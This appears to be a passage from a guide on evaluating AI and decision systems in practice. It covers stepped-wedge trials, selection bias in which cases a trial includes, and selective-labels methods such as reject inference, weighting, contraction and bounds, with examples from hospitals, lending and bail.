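A small pilot can't show whether patients do better with the tool, because that requires comparing them with similar patients treated without it. A hospital that wants to use the tool everywhere can get this comparison by introducing it one ward at a time, as in a staged software rollout, but in random order. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Kwong and colleagues cite the design when they discuss what should follow a silent trial.

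With four wards and five months, the schedule might look like this:

| Ward | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without | With | With | With | With |
| B | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| C | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| D | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

Comparing all the months with the tool to all the months without it can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the tool does nothing, but the average stay falls by 0.2 days each month as winter infections decline. The months with the tool come two months later on average, so the tool would appear to shorten stays by 0.4 days.

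To avoid this, statisticians estimate the effect of the ward and of the month separately from the effect of the tool. In the simplest version, the average outcome in ward i and month t is

Y(i, t) = ward(i) + month(t) + θ · x(i, t),

where x is 1 if the ward has the tool that month and 0 if it does not, and θ is the effect of the tool. In February, March and April, some wards have the tool and others don't, so the seasonal change affects both groups.

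Without a random order, the most enthusiastic ward would volunteer to go first, and its patients might improve for other reasons. Doctors who move between wards can still take new habits with them. By May every ward has the tool, so there is no comparison group for measuring effects that take a long time to appear.

Hospitals can also randomise individual patients. Corbin and colleagues built their software so that it can show doctors predictions for only a random selection of patients. This needs fewer patients than randomising whole wards, but a doctor may treat patients with and without predictions, and what she learns from the first group may affect how she treats the second.

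If a hospital shows an alert only for patients above a certain risk, it can estimate the alert's effect without randomising. With a threshold of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike, but doctors receive alerts only about those at 21%. Any difference in outcomes is then probably an effect of the alert. This comparison provides little evidence about patients at 60%, for whom the alert may matter more.

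Randomised trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using silent trials and stored data to choose which model to test. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 published trials and found that 70 reported a positive result on their main measure. That proportion may overstate how often AI systems help, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of a promising system, and a trial that finds nothing may never appear in a journal. The main measure may also be something other than patients' health. A trial in gastroenterology, one of the most common fields in the review, might count the polyps that doctors find without following patients to see whether fewer develop cancer.

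### Drug trials and the rules for medical devices

These stages partly resemble the phases of drug testing. Phase 1 of a drug trial tests safety and dose in a small group, and phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with existing treatment in a large trial, usually randomised, and phase 4 follows patients once the drug is on sale. A small live study of an AI system is similar to the first two phases, and a large randomised trial is similar to phase 3.

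McCradden, quoted by Adelaide University, says the silent trial has no equivalent in traditional research. Researchers must give a drug to a patient to learn how it affects her, but a model can make a prediction about a patient without being used in her care. Hospitals can therefore discard bad models at almost no risk, which is why McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard".

An AI system's results depend on local scanners, file formats and records, whereas a drug is the same in every hospital. The Toronto model failed in the hospital that had built it because the images arrived in a different format. A hospital therefore has good reason to run its own silent trial, even after a successful randomised trial elsewhere.

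Few AI devices on the market have gone through the later stages. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues examined the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only about 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness, meaning whether patients benefit. The team searched the register ClinicalTrials.gov and the database PubMed, so it may have missed trials that appear in neither, but these could hardly account for the remaining 1,300 or more devices.

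American rules allow this. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer must show the FDA that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Tests on stored images often suffice. The FDA asks for more evidence for the riskiest devices, usually including clinical studies.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device. Under EU guidance, software manufacturers should show that the output relates to the medical condition in question, that the software produces it reliably, and that it is clinically relevant for the intended patients. They can often do this with existing data, since the regulation requires new clinical investigations mainly for implants and devices in the highest risk class. McCradden would like silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI.

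Authorisation also leaves important choices to the hospital. The X-ray system in Greater Manchester already had the CE mark that allows its sale in Europe, but each site has to decide which of the 124 findings should make an X-ray urgent. Bramley and colleagues compared three options. With 18 findings, the system would mark 10.8% of all X-rays as urgent and catch 90.8% of the known cancers. With 41 findings, it would mark 37.9% and catch 97.3%. The hospitals' specialists chose 32 findings, with which the system would mark 21.6% of X-rays as urgent.

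## Which cases enter the trial

A trial measures how well a system handles the cases that reach it. If those cases are easier or harder than the ones it will face in full use, the measured accuracy will be wrong, even if the researchers score every answer correctly. Statisticians call this selection bias, an error caused by systematic differences between the observed cases and the cases the claim is about.

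Suppose 80% of the lender's applications are simple, from sole traders with one business and tidy accounts, and 20% are complicated. The system decides 98% of the simple ones and 70% of the complicated ones correctly. During the trial the staff choose which applications to give it, and because they don't yet trust it, 95% of the ones they choose are simple. The trial then shows an accuracy of

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

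In real use the accuracy would be

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% = 92.4%.

The error rate more than doubles, from 3.4% to 7.6%. On 1,000 applications a month, the lender would expect 34 mistakes and get 76.

If t is the share of simple applications in the trial and r their share in real use, the trial overstates accuracy by

(t − r) × (accuracy on simple − accuracy on complicated) = 0.15 × 28 points = 4.2 points.

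A skewed mix therefore doesn't bias the result if the system handles both kinds equally well. The bias can also make the system look worse than it is, as it would if the underwriters kept the simple applications and gave the system only the ones that puzzled them.

### How the mix changes

People who choose cases for a trial often choose clear ones. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a study that tested trained police officers on recognising the effects of drugs. The researchers included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was apparent on a cursory check. In a laboratory study, officers were less accurate with people who had taken a lower dose, so the study of arrested drivers probably left out the hardest cases.

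Asking for volunteers can have a similar effect. If the lender offers a quicker decision to applicants who agree to take part, those with online accounts and nothing awkward to explain may be the first to accept. Short trials also favour frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day trial reaches about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. This bias would affect a trial of an AI system that answers customers' questions, though perhaps not the lender's trial, since its applicants might apply only once.

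Software may also filter out cases before anyone sees them. OpenAI's replay study left out conversations with file attachments, and a lender's program might skip applications with missing pages. The excluded cases are often unusual. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives the example of chest X-rays from portable machines, which are likely to come from sicker patients. A study that excludes these images loses many of the serious cases.

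Image quality has the same effect in screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an AI system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed nurses using a Google system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were working fast and often in poor light. An accuracy figure from gradable images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected and who had to see a specialist on another day.

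A trial can also miss a season. The silent trial that Rigny and colleagues ran in London included all admissions to the hospital's cardiac services, but only from January to June. If the lender's customers pay tax in January and July, a trial from March to May won't show how the system reads a bank statement from just after a large tax payment.

Finally, a successful trial can change the mix of cases. Once the system has done well for six months, staff may start sending it applications that used to go to a specialist, such as those from partnerships or from people with income abroad. These may be a new type of task, for which the system has no track record.

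### How large the effect can be

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because doctors often use a test on different patients from those in the original study. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) examined a dipstick test for urinary infections in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before anyone ran the test, the clinicians estimated how likely each patient was to have an infection. The test caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients they thought likely to have one, and 56% among the other 259. The second figure is imprecise. Its published 95% interval is 3% to 79%, though the 3% may be a misprint. Even so, the two groups' intervals don't overlap, because the first group's starts at 82%.

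*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens. Many diseases range from barely present to severe, and a test is most likely to be wrong about people near the dividing line. A study that compares very sick patients with healthy people includes few of these borderline cases. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If one person in ten has an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time with the first pair of figures, but only 50% with the second. A loan system would also look better than it is in a trial that left out applicants on the border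 between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

The average effect in published studies is smaller and less certain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) compared 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number:

[Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)].

The diagnostic odds ratio was 1.5 times higher in studies that did not take patients in the order they arrived. That would make a test with 88% sensitivity and specificity look like one with 90%. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, the ratio was 4.9 times higher, enough to make 80% look like 90%, but the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with no effect. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, found lower accuracy. *Diagnostic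 performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a tuberculosis test, found that removing four studies that had recruited people not suspected of having the disease made little difference to its results.

Selection can also distort a randomised trial. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began a trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other programmers refused to join the trial.

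The programmers chose their tasks before the draw, so the draw made the comparison fair only for the tasks they submitted. Those tasks took 4% less time with AI among new recruits and 18% less among people who had been in an earlier METR study, and both results are compatible with no saving. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger but can't say by how much, because the programmers didn't submit the tasks needed to measure it. It also suspects that cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 made people choosier.

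### Weighting each group by its real share

The lender can correct a skewed mix if it knows the real one. The chance that the system decides a random application correctly is

P(correct) = Σ P(group g) × P(correct | group g).

The trial gives the wrong value for the first factor, the size of each group. But it gives a fair estimate of the second, the accuracy within each group, if the applications it includes are typical of their group. The lender therefore keeps the accuracies from the trial and replaces the group sizes with those from real use:

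0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% = 92.4%.

This is the same as weighting each complicated application in the trial by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each simple one by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. To know the real shares, the lender has to classify all its incoming applications, including those that never enter the trial.

The weighted estimate is no longer biased, but it is imprecise because a trial of 200 applications with this mix contains only 10 complicated ones. If the system gets 7 of the 10 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on complicated applications runs from about 35% to 93%. Even if the 98% for simple applications were exact, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 97%.

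Weighting also fails if the staff chose the easiest of the complicated applications. Suppose the system would get only half of all complicated applications right, but 70% of the ones the staff picked. The weighted estimate would still be 92.4%, but the true figure would be 88.4%. METR's trial has the same problem with its missing tasks. The programmers held them back because of how much time they expected AI to save, so weighting by something like programming language or project size would probably not have corrected the result.

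### Kinds of case with no chance of appearing

If the staff never send the system a complicated application, weighting can't help, because the weight would be 0.20 / 0 and there would be no results to apply it to. Weighting requires overlap, which means that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of being observed. Without overlap, the lender knows only that the overall accuracy is between 78.4% (if the system gets every complicated application wrong) and 98.4% (if it gets them all right). Adding another 10,000 simple applications to the trial would not narrow that range.

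A gap like this is easy to miss when the categories are broad. Suppose the complicated applications include those with foreign income, and the staff always send the foreign-income ones to a specialist. The calculation still produces a number, but that number is based on the assumption that the system handles foreign income as well as it handles other complications.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the effect of missing cases from the way a result changes over time. Wang and colleagues do this for people who rarely use a product. When a product has many such people, the bias after k days is roughly b/k for some constant b, so doubling the length of a trial only halves the bias. If h(k) is the result after k days and a is the true value, then h(k) = a + b/k, and

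k · h(k) − (k − 1) · h(k − 1) = a.

In a simulated 14-day trial with a true effect of 0.333, this method reduced the average bias from 0.022 to −0.002. When the simulated users also responded more strongly to the new feature at first, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013. The method works because rare users occasionally appear and the bias shrinks predictably. It provides no information about someone with no chance of appearing, such as an applicant whose file always goes to a specialist.

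### Choosing cases by rule

The simplest way to prevent a skewed mix is for staff not to choose the cases. Software can select applications at random as they arrive, before anyone has read them. It can also take every case, as in the Stanford silent trial of Corbin and colleagues, where each signed test order triggered a prediction.

A random sample matches the real mix of cases except for chance variation, but it may contain very few cases of a rare kind. If 1% of applicants have foreign income, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A quota avoids this by fixing how many cases of each kind the trial will include. The lender then selects at random within each kind and weights the results afterwards. The table compares three trials of 200 applications, assuming that the system gets 70% of the complicated applications right in each trial.

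| How the lender chooses | Simple | Complicated | 95% interval for accuracy on complicated ones | Margin of error on weighted overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pick | 190 | 10 | 35–93% | ±5.9 points |
| Random sample | 160 | 40 | 53–83% | ±3.3 points |
| Equal quotas | 100 | 100 | 60–79% | ±2.8 points |

Most of the gain in precision comes from replacing the staff's choice with a random sample. Quotas add a little precision to the overall figure and more to the figure for complicated applications, but they help only with groups the lender has recognised in advance.

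*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that used a form of quota to test another system for diabetic retinopathy. The system's maker funded the trial, which recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with retinopathy. A statistician who could see neither the system's answers nor the diagnoses decided when to start. This recruitment supplied 101 of the 198 people with retinopathy in the final analysis.

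It also brought in 218 of the 621 people without the disease, who might differ from ordinary healthy patients. A correction for this, which the researchers had planned before the trial, raised the specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned no such correction for sensitivity, which was 87.2%. If patients with high blood sugar tend to have more advanced and therefore more visible disease, that figure may be slightly too high. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The researchers say the likely reasons for the drop include the trial's lower selection and spectrum bias and its better reference photographs, which covered more of the retina.

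Abràmoff and colleagues also accounted for the people left out of their main analysis. Of the 892 who completed all procedures, 73 were left out, 40 because the experts had produced no complete diagnosis and 33 because the system had rated their images too poor. Almost half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those in the analysis. The researchers then assumed the system had been wrong about all 40 people without a diagnosis. This lowered the sensitivity to 80.7%, still high enough to rule out the 75% they had set as unacceptable.

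That calculation leaves out the 33 people with poor images, 10 of whom had the disease. Adding these 10 to the main analysis as missed cases would lower the sensitivity to about 83%. This may be too harsh, since a clinic could send anyone with an unreadable image to a specialist. Readers can make this calculation only because the researchers reported the exclusions.

The lender can keep a similar log, with the reason for each exclusion. Suppose it selects 200 applications, the software can't read 20 of them, and the system gets 171 of the remaining 180 right. Its accuracy on readable files is 95%. Its accuracy on all 200 would be between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on how it did on the other 20. The log lets the lender calculate how large the bias from known exclusions could be, though it doesn't prevent selection bias.

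Such records also help anyone who wants to use another organisation's results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that automated decision systems are usually developed for a different population, task or environment from the one where they are used, so buyers often can't rely on a vendor's figures. If the vendor reports accuracy separately for simple and complicated applications, the lender can at least weight those figures by its own share of each. Many studies lack even a realistic sample. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* rated all 36 studies it reviewed as having a high risk of bias in participant selection, mostly because they used small samples, a single hospital, or artificial material such as exam questions.

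### Starting with the easy cases

The lender has good reason to let the system decide only easy applications by itself at first. New underwriters also start with simple files, and a wrong decision on a complicated loan may cost more. The lender can still run the system in shadow on all the other applications and observe its answers.

Observing everything takes work, because someone has to score the answers, and complicated files take longest to check. If the lender can't observe that broadly, it can make a narrower claim. The 98% accuracy on simple applications is sound evidence for letting the system decide those applications, provided that the lender uses the same written rule to identify them in the trial and afterwards. It would be a mistake to use the trial's 96.6% as a forecast for all applications.

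Broad observation is practical for this lender. The system can decide some of the simple applications while the software logs its answers to all 1,000 each month. That gives the lender about 200 complicated applications a month to examine, although it still won't learn whether the applicants the underwriters refused would have repaid.

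## Outcomes that are seen only after certain decisions

A lender that logs the system's answer to every application still can't score all of those answers. Suppose that in one month the underwriters approved 600 of 1,000 applications, and 30 of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 5%. The system would also have approved 600. The underwriters approved 450 of these, and 15 of those borrowers defaulted. The underwriters refused the other 150, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The system's default rate would have been 15 / 600 = 2.5% if all 150 had repaid, and 165 / 600 = 27.5% if none had.

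The known outcomes look promising for the system. Of the 150 people whom the underwriters approved but the system would have refused, 15 (10%) defaulted, compared with 3.3% of the 450 whom both would have approved. The system would have done better than the underwriters if fewer than 15 of the 150 people whom only it would have approved had defaulted, but the lender's files don't contain that number.

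Outcomes that are seen only after certain decisions are called selective labels, and much of the research on them concerns bail. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. If a released defendant misses the court date or commits another crime, the records will show it. A jailed defendant has no chance to do either, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools for decisions about release. The core problem, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

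A model trained on such data also learns a different probability from the one its developers want. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference using the outcome Y, the recorded features X and the human decision D. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with this file repays. The records give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of repayment for an applicant with this file whom an underwriter also considered a good risk.

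### Assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones

Reject inference is lenders' term for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest form assumes that they would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. If the 150 default at the same 3.3% rate as the 450, there are five more defaults and the system's rate is 3.3%. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption.

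| Assumed default rate among the 150 | Defaults among them | System's default rate on all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3.3% (same as the 450) | 5 | 3.3% |
| 6.7% (twice as high) | 10 | 4.2% |
| 10% (three times as high) | 15 | 5.0% |
| 20% (six times as high) | 30 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 150 | 27.5% |

The second row is probably too optimistic. An underwriter who refuses someone with a good file usually has a reason, such as a worrying phone call that nobody wrote down. Lenders can allow for this by multiplying the estimated rate by some factor. In this example, the system beats the underwriters if the factor is below three. But the lender has never lent to these people, so its own records can't show whether the right factor is 1.5 or 5.

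Some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders, may be able to show whether they repaid. These records probably make refused applicants as a group look safer than they are, because they cover only those whom another lender checked and approved.

In medicine, people often count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives the example of cardiovascular disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records may recommend tests for women less often than for men, which would continue the undertesting. Training only on tested patients avoids the false "healthy" labels, but it discards much of the data, and the model may not work for untested patients.

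Two reasonable ways of estimating missing outcomes can lead to very different systems. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined models that predict whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Developers can estimate the missing outcome from the most similar patients whose outcomes are known, but they have to decide what counts as similar. The study found that models trained with different estimates performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes yet made drastically different predictions for the others, so developers could not have learned which model to trust by testing on known outcomes.

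### Weighting by the chance of approval

Underwriters approve some kinds of applicant more often than others, and the lender can allow for this by letting each approved loan stand in for refused ones of the same kind. A loan of a kind that underwriters approve half the time then counts twice. In general, its weight is

1 / P(approved | what the file shows).

Suppose 400 of the system's 600 applicants have a steady income and 200 have a seasonal one. The underwriters approved 360 of the steady group (90%), of whom nine defaulted, and 90 of the seasonal group (45%), of whom six defaulted. The weighted number of defaults is

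9 / 0.90 + 6 / 0.45 = 10 + 13.3 = 23.3,

or 3.9% of the 600. The unweighted 3.3% was lower because the underwriters had approved relatively few of the riskier seasonal applicants.

Weighting assumes that, among applicants with the same file, those the underwriters approved were as likely to repay as those they refused. If the underwriters refused the ice-cream sellers who sounded evasive on the phone and approved the rest, the 3.9% estimate is still too low.

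It also requires overlap, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels often violate it even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. The underwriter tries to predict the same outcome as the system, so the applicants who are easiest to refuse never receive a loan. Similarly, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so a risk model for that state would have no outcomes for them.

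Kinds of applicant that underwriters very rarely approve are also a problem. If underwriters lend to one in 50 applicants with a recent bankruptcy, each such loan counts 50 times. A single default would then add 50 / 600, or more than eight percentage points, to the system's estimated default rate.

The cardiac arrest researchers face both difficulties. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that whether anyone observes a patient's outcome depends on the doctors' forecast of recovery, which is the judgement the model is meant to support. Things doctors notice at the bedside but don't record may also affect whether the outcome is observed. The paper therefore considers the assumptions behind weighting hard to justify here.

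### Lenient and strict decision-makers

If some underwriters are more lenient than others, the lenient ones' loans show what happens to people whom the strict ones would refuse. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The method requires cases to be assigned to decision-makers at random, so that each receives a similar mix.

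Suppose each underwriter has received 500 random applications. The most lenient one approved 400 (80%), and 28 of those borrowers defaulted. A colleague of average strictness approved 300 (60%), and 15 defaulted. To test how the system would do with an approval rate of 60%, the lender follows these steps:

1. Take the 500 applications that went to the most lenient underwriter, and set aside the 100 that she refused.
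2. Rank the 400 approved applications by the system's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until 300 remain, which is 60% of 500.
4. Count the defaults among the 300. The lender knows all these outcomes because all 300 people received loans.
5. Compare this number with the 15 defaults of the colleague who approved the same share of a similar set of applications.

If the count is nine, the system's default rate is 3%, compared with the colleague's 5%. The difference of six defaults could easily be due to chance, so the lender would need more applications to be confident.

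The underwriters' unrecorded knowledge doesn't invalidate this comparison. The phone calls influenced which 400 loans the lenient underwriter made, but the system only removes loans from that set, so the outcome of every loan in the comparison is known.

However, the 3% comes from a combined rule, in which the lenient underwriter first refuses 100 people and the system then refuses another 100. If the system worked alone, its 300 safest applicants might include some of the people she refused. The 3% is a good estimate for the system alone only if it would also refuse most of those people. The method also can't test an approval rate above 80%, because no underwriter approved a larger share. If the lenient underwriter handled only a few cases, she may have approved so many because she happened to receive good applications, which would make the system look better than it is.

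*The Selective Labels Problem* reports tests of contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, several of the same researchers (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated bail decisions in which an algorithm's predictions determined which defendants went to jail. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or the share jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

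These figures depend on stronger assumptions than contraction does. To reduce crime while jailing as many people as before, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom judges jailed, and there is no record of what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate it, using the differences between judges to check how far the jailed defendants might differ from released ones with similar records. They also acknowledge that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequity. The lender has the same problem if its underwriters refuse some applicants on suspicion of money laundering, since a money launderer may repay on time.

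Another way to use lenient decision-makers is to extrapolate from them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, study New York City bail judges, who are assigned to cases almost at random. No judge releases nearly everyone, so the researchers use existing judges' results to estimate the misconduct rate among such a judge's defendants, which would be close to the average for all defendants. They report that correcting for the missing outcomes in this way made their algorithms' predictions more accurate.

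For the lender, the default rate rises from 5% at an approval rate of 60% to 7% at 80%. A straight line through these points reaches 9% at 100% approval, or 45 defaults among 500 people. But the 100 applicants rejected at 80% approval may default much more often than the line implies. If half of them defaulted, the total would be 28 + 50 = 78, or 15.6%. The more applicants the most lenient decision-maker rejects, the more the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the line.

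The lenient underwriter made 100 more loans than her colleague and had 13 more defaults. If she approved everyone he would have approved, plus 100 more, the default rate for borrowers on the border between them would be 13%. But she may instead be worse at telling good risks from bad ones, in which case the 13% figure would not be a reliable estimate for those borrowers.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* illustrates the danger with three hypothetical judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Each sees 600 negligent and 400 careful people. The first finds 590 people liable, of whom 20 were careful. The third finds only 510 liable, of whom 180 were careful. A careful person is nine times as likely to be found liable by the third judge as by the first, even though the third appears more lenient. The first judge finds 80 more people liable because he makes 240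 more correct findings of liability and 160 fewer false ones, so the difference does not represent 80 borderline cases.

Contraction doesn't depend on that assumption, because it never subtracts one underwriter's results from another's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) regards contraction and similar methods as largely heuristic, and gives the idea a firmer theoretical basis. It treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but is unrelated to the unrecorded features of the case. Among other conditions, the assignment must be random, and decision-makers must still decide differently on cases with the same recorded features. The paper then works out when such data determine a model's error rate exactly and when they only limit it to a range.

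### When experts refuse every time

All underwriters, even the most lenient, would reject certain loan applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using this agreement as information about the outcomes. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because the records contain a decision for every case. Where the predicted chance of approval is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' judgement as the outcome. For the remaining kinds of case, there is always some chance of observing the outcome, so weighting can correct for the missing ones.

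They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate each report. The records show whether the child was living away from home within the next two years if the report was investigated, but contain no comparable outcome otherwise. The data covered 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children, with over 800 variables per referral.

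On the real data, adding the experts' confident judgements made no difference to overall performance. Call workers rarely dismissed calls predictably, so the method had few cases to add. The researchers then changed the data so that workers dismissed many more calls predictably. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those calls, but a test that used only investigated cases did not show this.

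The second experiment shows what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence for the remedy. The researchers constructed the data so that every dismissed call was harmless. The simulated experts were therefore never wrong about the cases the method takes from them. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for later work any case where experts agree because they share a misconception or a bias, although this is also where a lender would most want an independent system.

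The method has a further weakness in lending, where an underwriter who refuses a loan doesn't necessarily expect the applicant to default. At typical interest rates, a lender may lose money on a group of borrowers even if only 15% or 20% of them default. Suppose underwriters nearly always refuse people who have been in business for less than a year, and 40 of the system's 150 extra applicants are in that group. Counting all 40 as defaults would raise the system's rate by 6.7 percentage points. If only one in five would default, the correct increase is 1.3 points.

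Asking experts for their forecast avoids this error. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* divides cardiac arrest patients into those whose outcome is certain and those whose outcome is uncertain because of the treatment decision. The researchers use ordinary measures of accuracy for the first group and compare the model with experts' guesses about what would have happened for the second. Reporting the two results separately lets a reader give less weight to the guesses. The lender could ask a senior underwriter to estimate the chance of default for each of the 150, and keep the result separate from the known 3.3%.

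### Reporting a range

The lender can also report that the system's default rate is between 2.5% and 27.5%. This range, or bound, requires no assumption about the refused applicants. It is too wide for a decision, but mild assumptions narrow it. If the 150 would default at least as often as the 450, but no more than 20% of the time, then between five and 30 of them would default, and the range becomes 3.3% to 7.5%. Anyone who thinks 20% is too low can recalculate the range with another figure.

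An evaluator can tell which of two systems is better even when the range of possible default rates for each is wide. Suppose a second system would approve the same 150 refused applicants, together with a different 450 of those whom the underwriters approved, and 20 of its 450 defaulted. Its default rate lies between 3.3% and 28.3%, which overlaps almost completely with the first system's range. But because the 150 are the same people in both cases, they add the same number of defaults to each total, and the first system has five fewer defaults however many of them would have defaulted.

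Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this kind of reasoning for regulators who want to know whether a fairer system would be equally accurate. They judge a system by its error rate in each of two groups of people and by the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. A system is on the frontier if no other possible system does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. When some outcomes are missing, a regulator must use the same guess about them to judge the system and its rivals. It would be inconsistent to judge one system as if refused applicants would default and another as if they would repay.

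The paper offers two methods. The first works however the existing decision-makers chose, but only when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. If the system in use cannot be on the frontier under any possible set of missing outcomes, the method constructs a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. A lender could adopt such a system without learning whether the people it refused would have repaid.

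The second way works for any measure but assumes that the recorded features explain everything relevant about who was observed, and that overlap holds. It uses weighting to give an exact estimate, with margins of error and a formal test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The unrecorded phone call breaks these assumptions, so the added precision is of little use to a lender whose underwriters rely on such calls. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and applications to real data are still in preparation. Nobody yet knows how often the first method will give a firm conclusion in practice.

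### Granting some loans at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the refused applicants and see what happens. The lender draws 50 of the 150 by lot and grants them the loans they asked for. Suppose four default, or 8%. At that rate 12 of the 150 would default, so the estimate for the system is

(15 + 150 × 4/50) / 600 = 27 / 600 = 4.5%.

Four defaults in 50 loans are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19% (95% interval). Treating the 15 known defaults as fixed puts the system's overall rate between about 3.0% and 7.3%. These 50 loans narrow the original range by more than four fifths, without any assumption about why the underwriters refused. The range still includes the underwriters' 5%, so the lender can't yet tell whether the system or the underwriters are better.

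The random draw alone should decide who receives the 50 loans. If an underwriter can remove an applicant because she has a bad feeling about him, her judgement again determines whose outcome the lender sees. If there are good grounds to exclude some applicants, such as suspected fraud, the lender should exclude them before the draw and limit its claim to the rest. Staff should also handle the 50 loans like any others. If someone phones these borrowers after every late payment, fewer of them may default than would under ordinary handling.

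The chances in the draw don't have to be equal. The lender could give the 100 applicants whom the system rates safest a 40% chance of a loan and the other 50 a 20% chance, which gives the same expected number of loans but fewer to riskier people. It then counts each loan in the first group 2.5 times and each in the second five times. This is the weighting method again, but its main weakness doesn't arise because the lender chose the probabilities itself, so it knows them exactly and knows that they have nothing to do with unrecorded phone calls.

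How much a lender should spend on such learning depends on how long it will use what it learns. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, treats this as a trade-off between the immediate cost of accepting someone and the value of seeing the outcome for later decisions. When little is known about a kind of applicant, the best policy accepts people who look slightly unprofitable and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A lender that plans to lend to sole traders for ten years therefore has more reason to make these loans than one testing the market for a few months.

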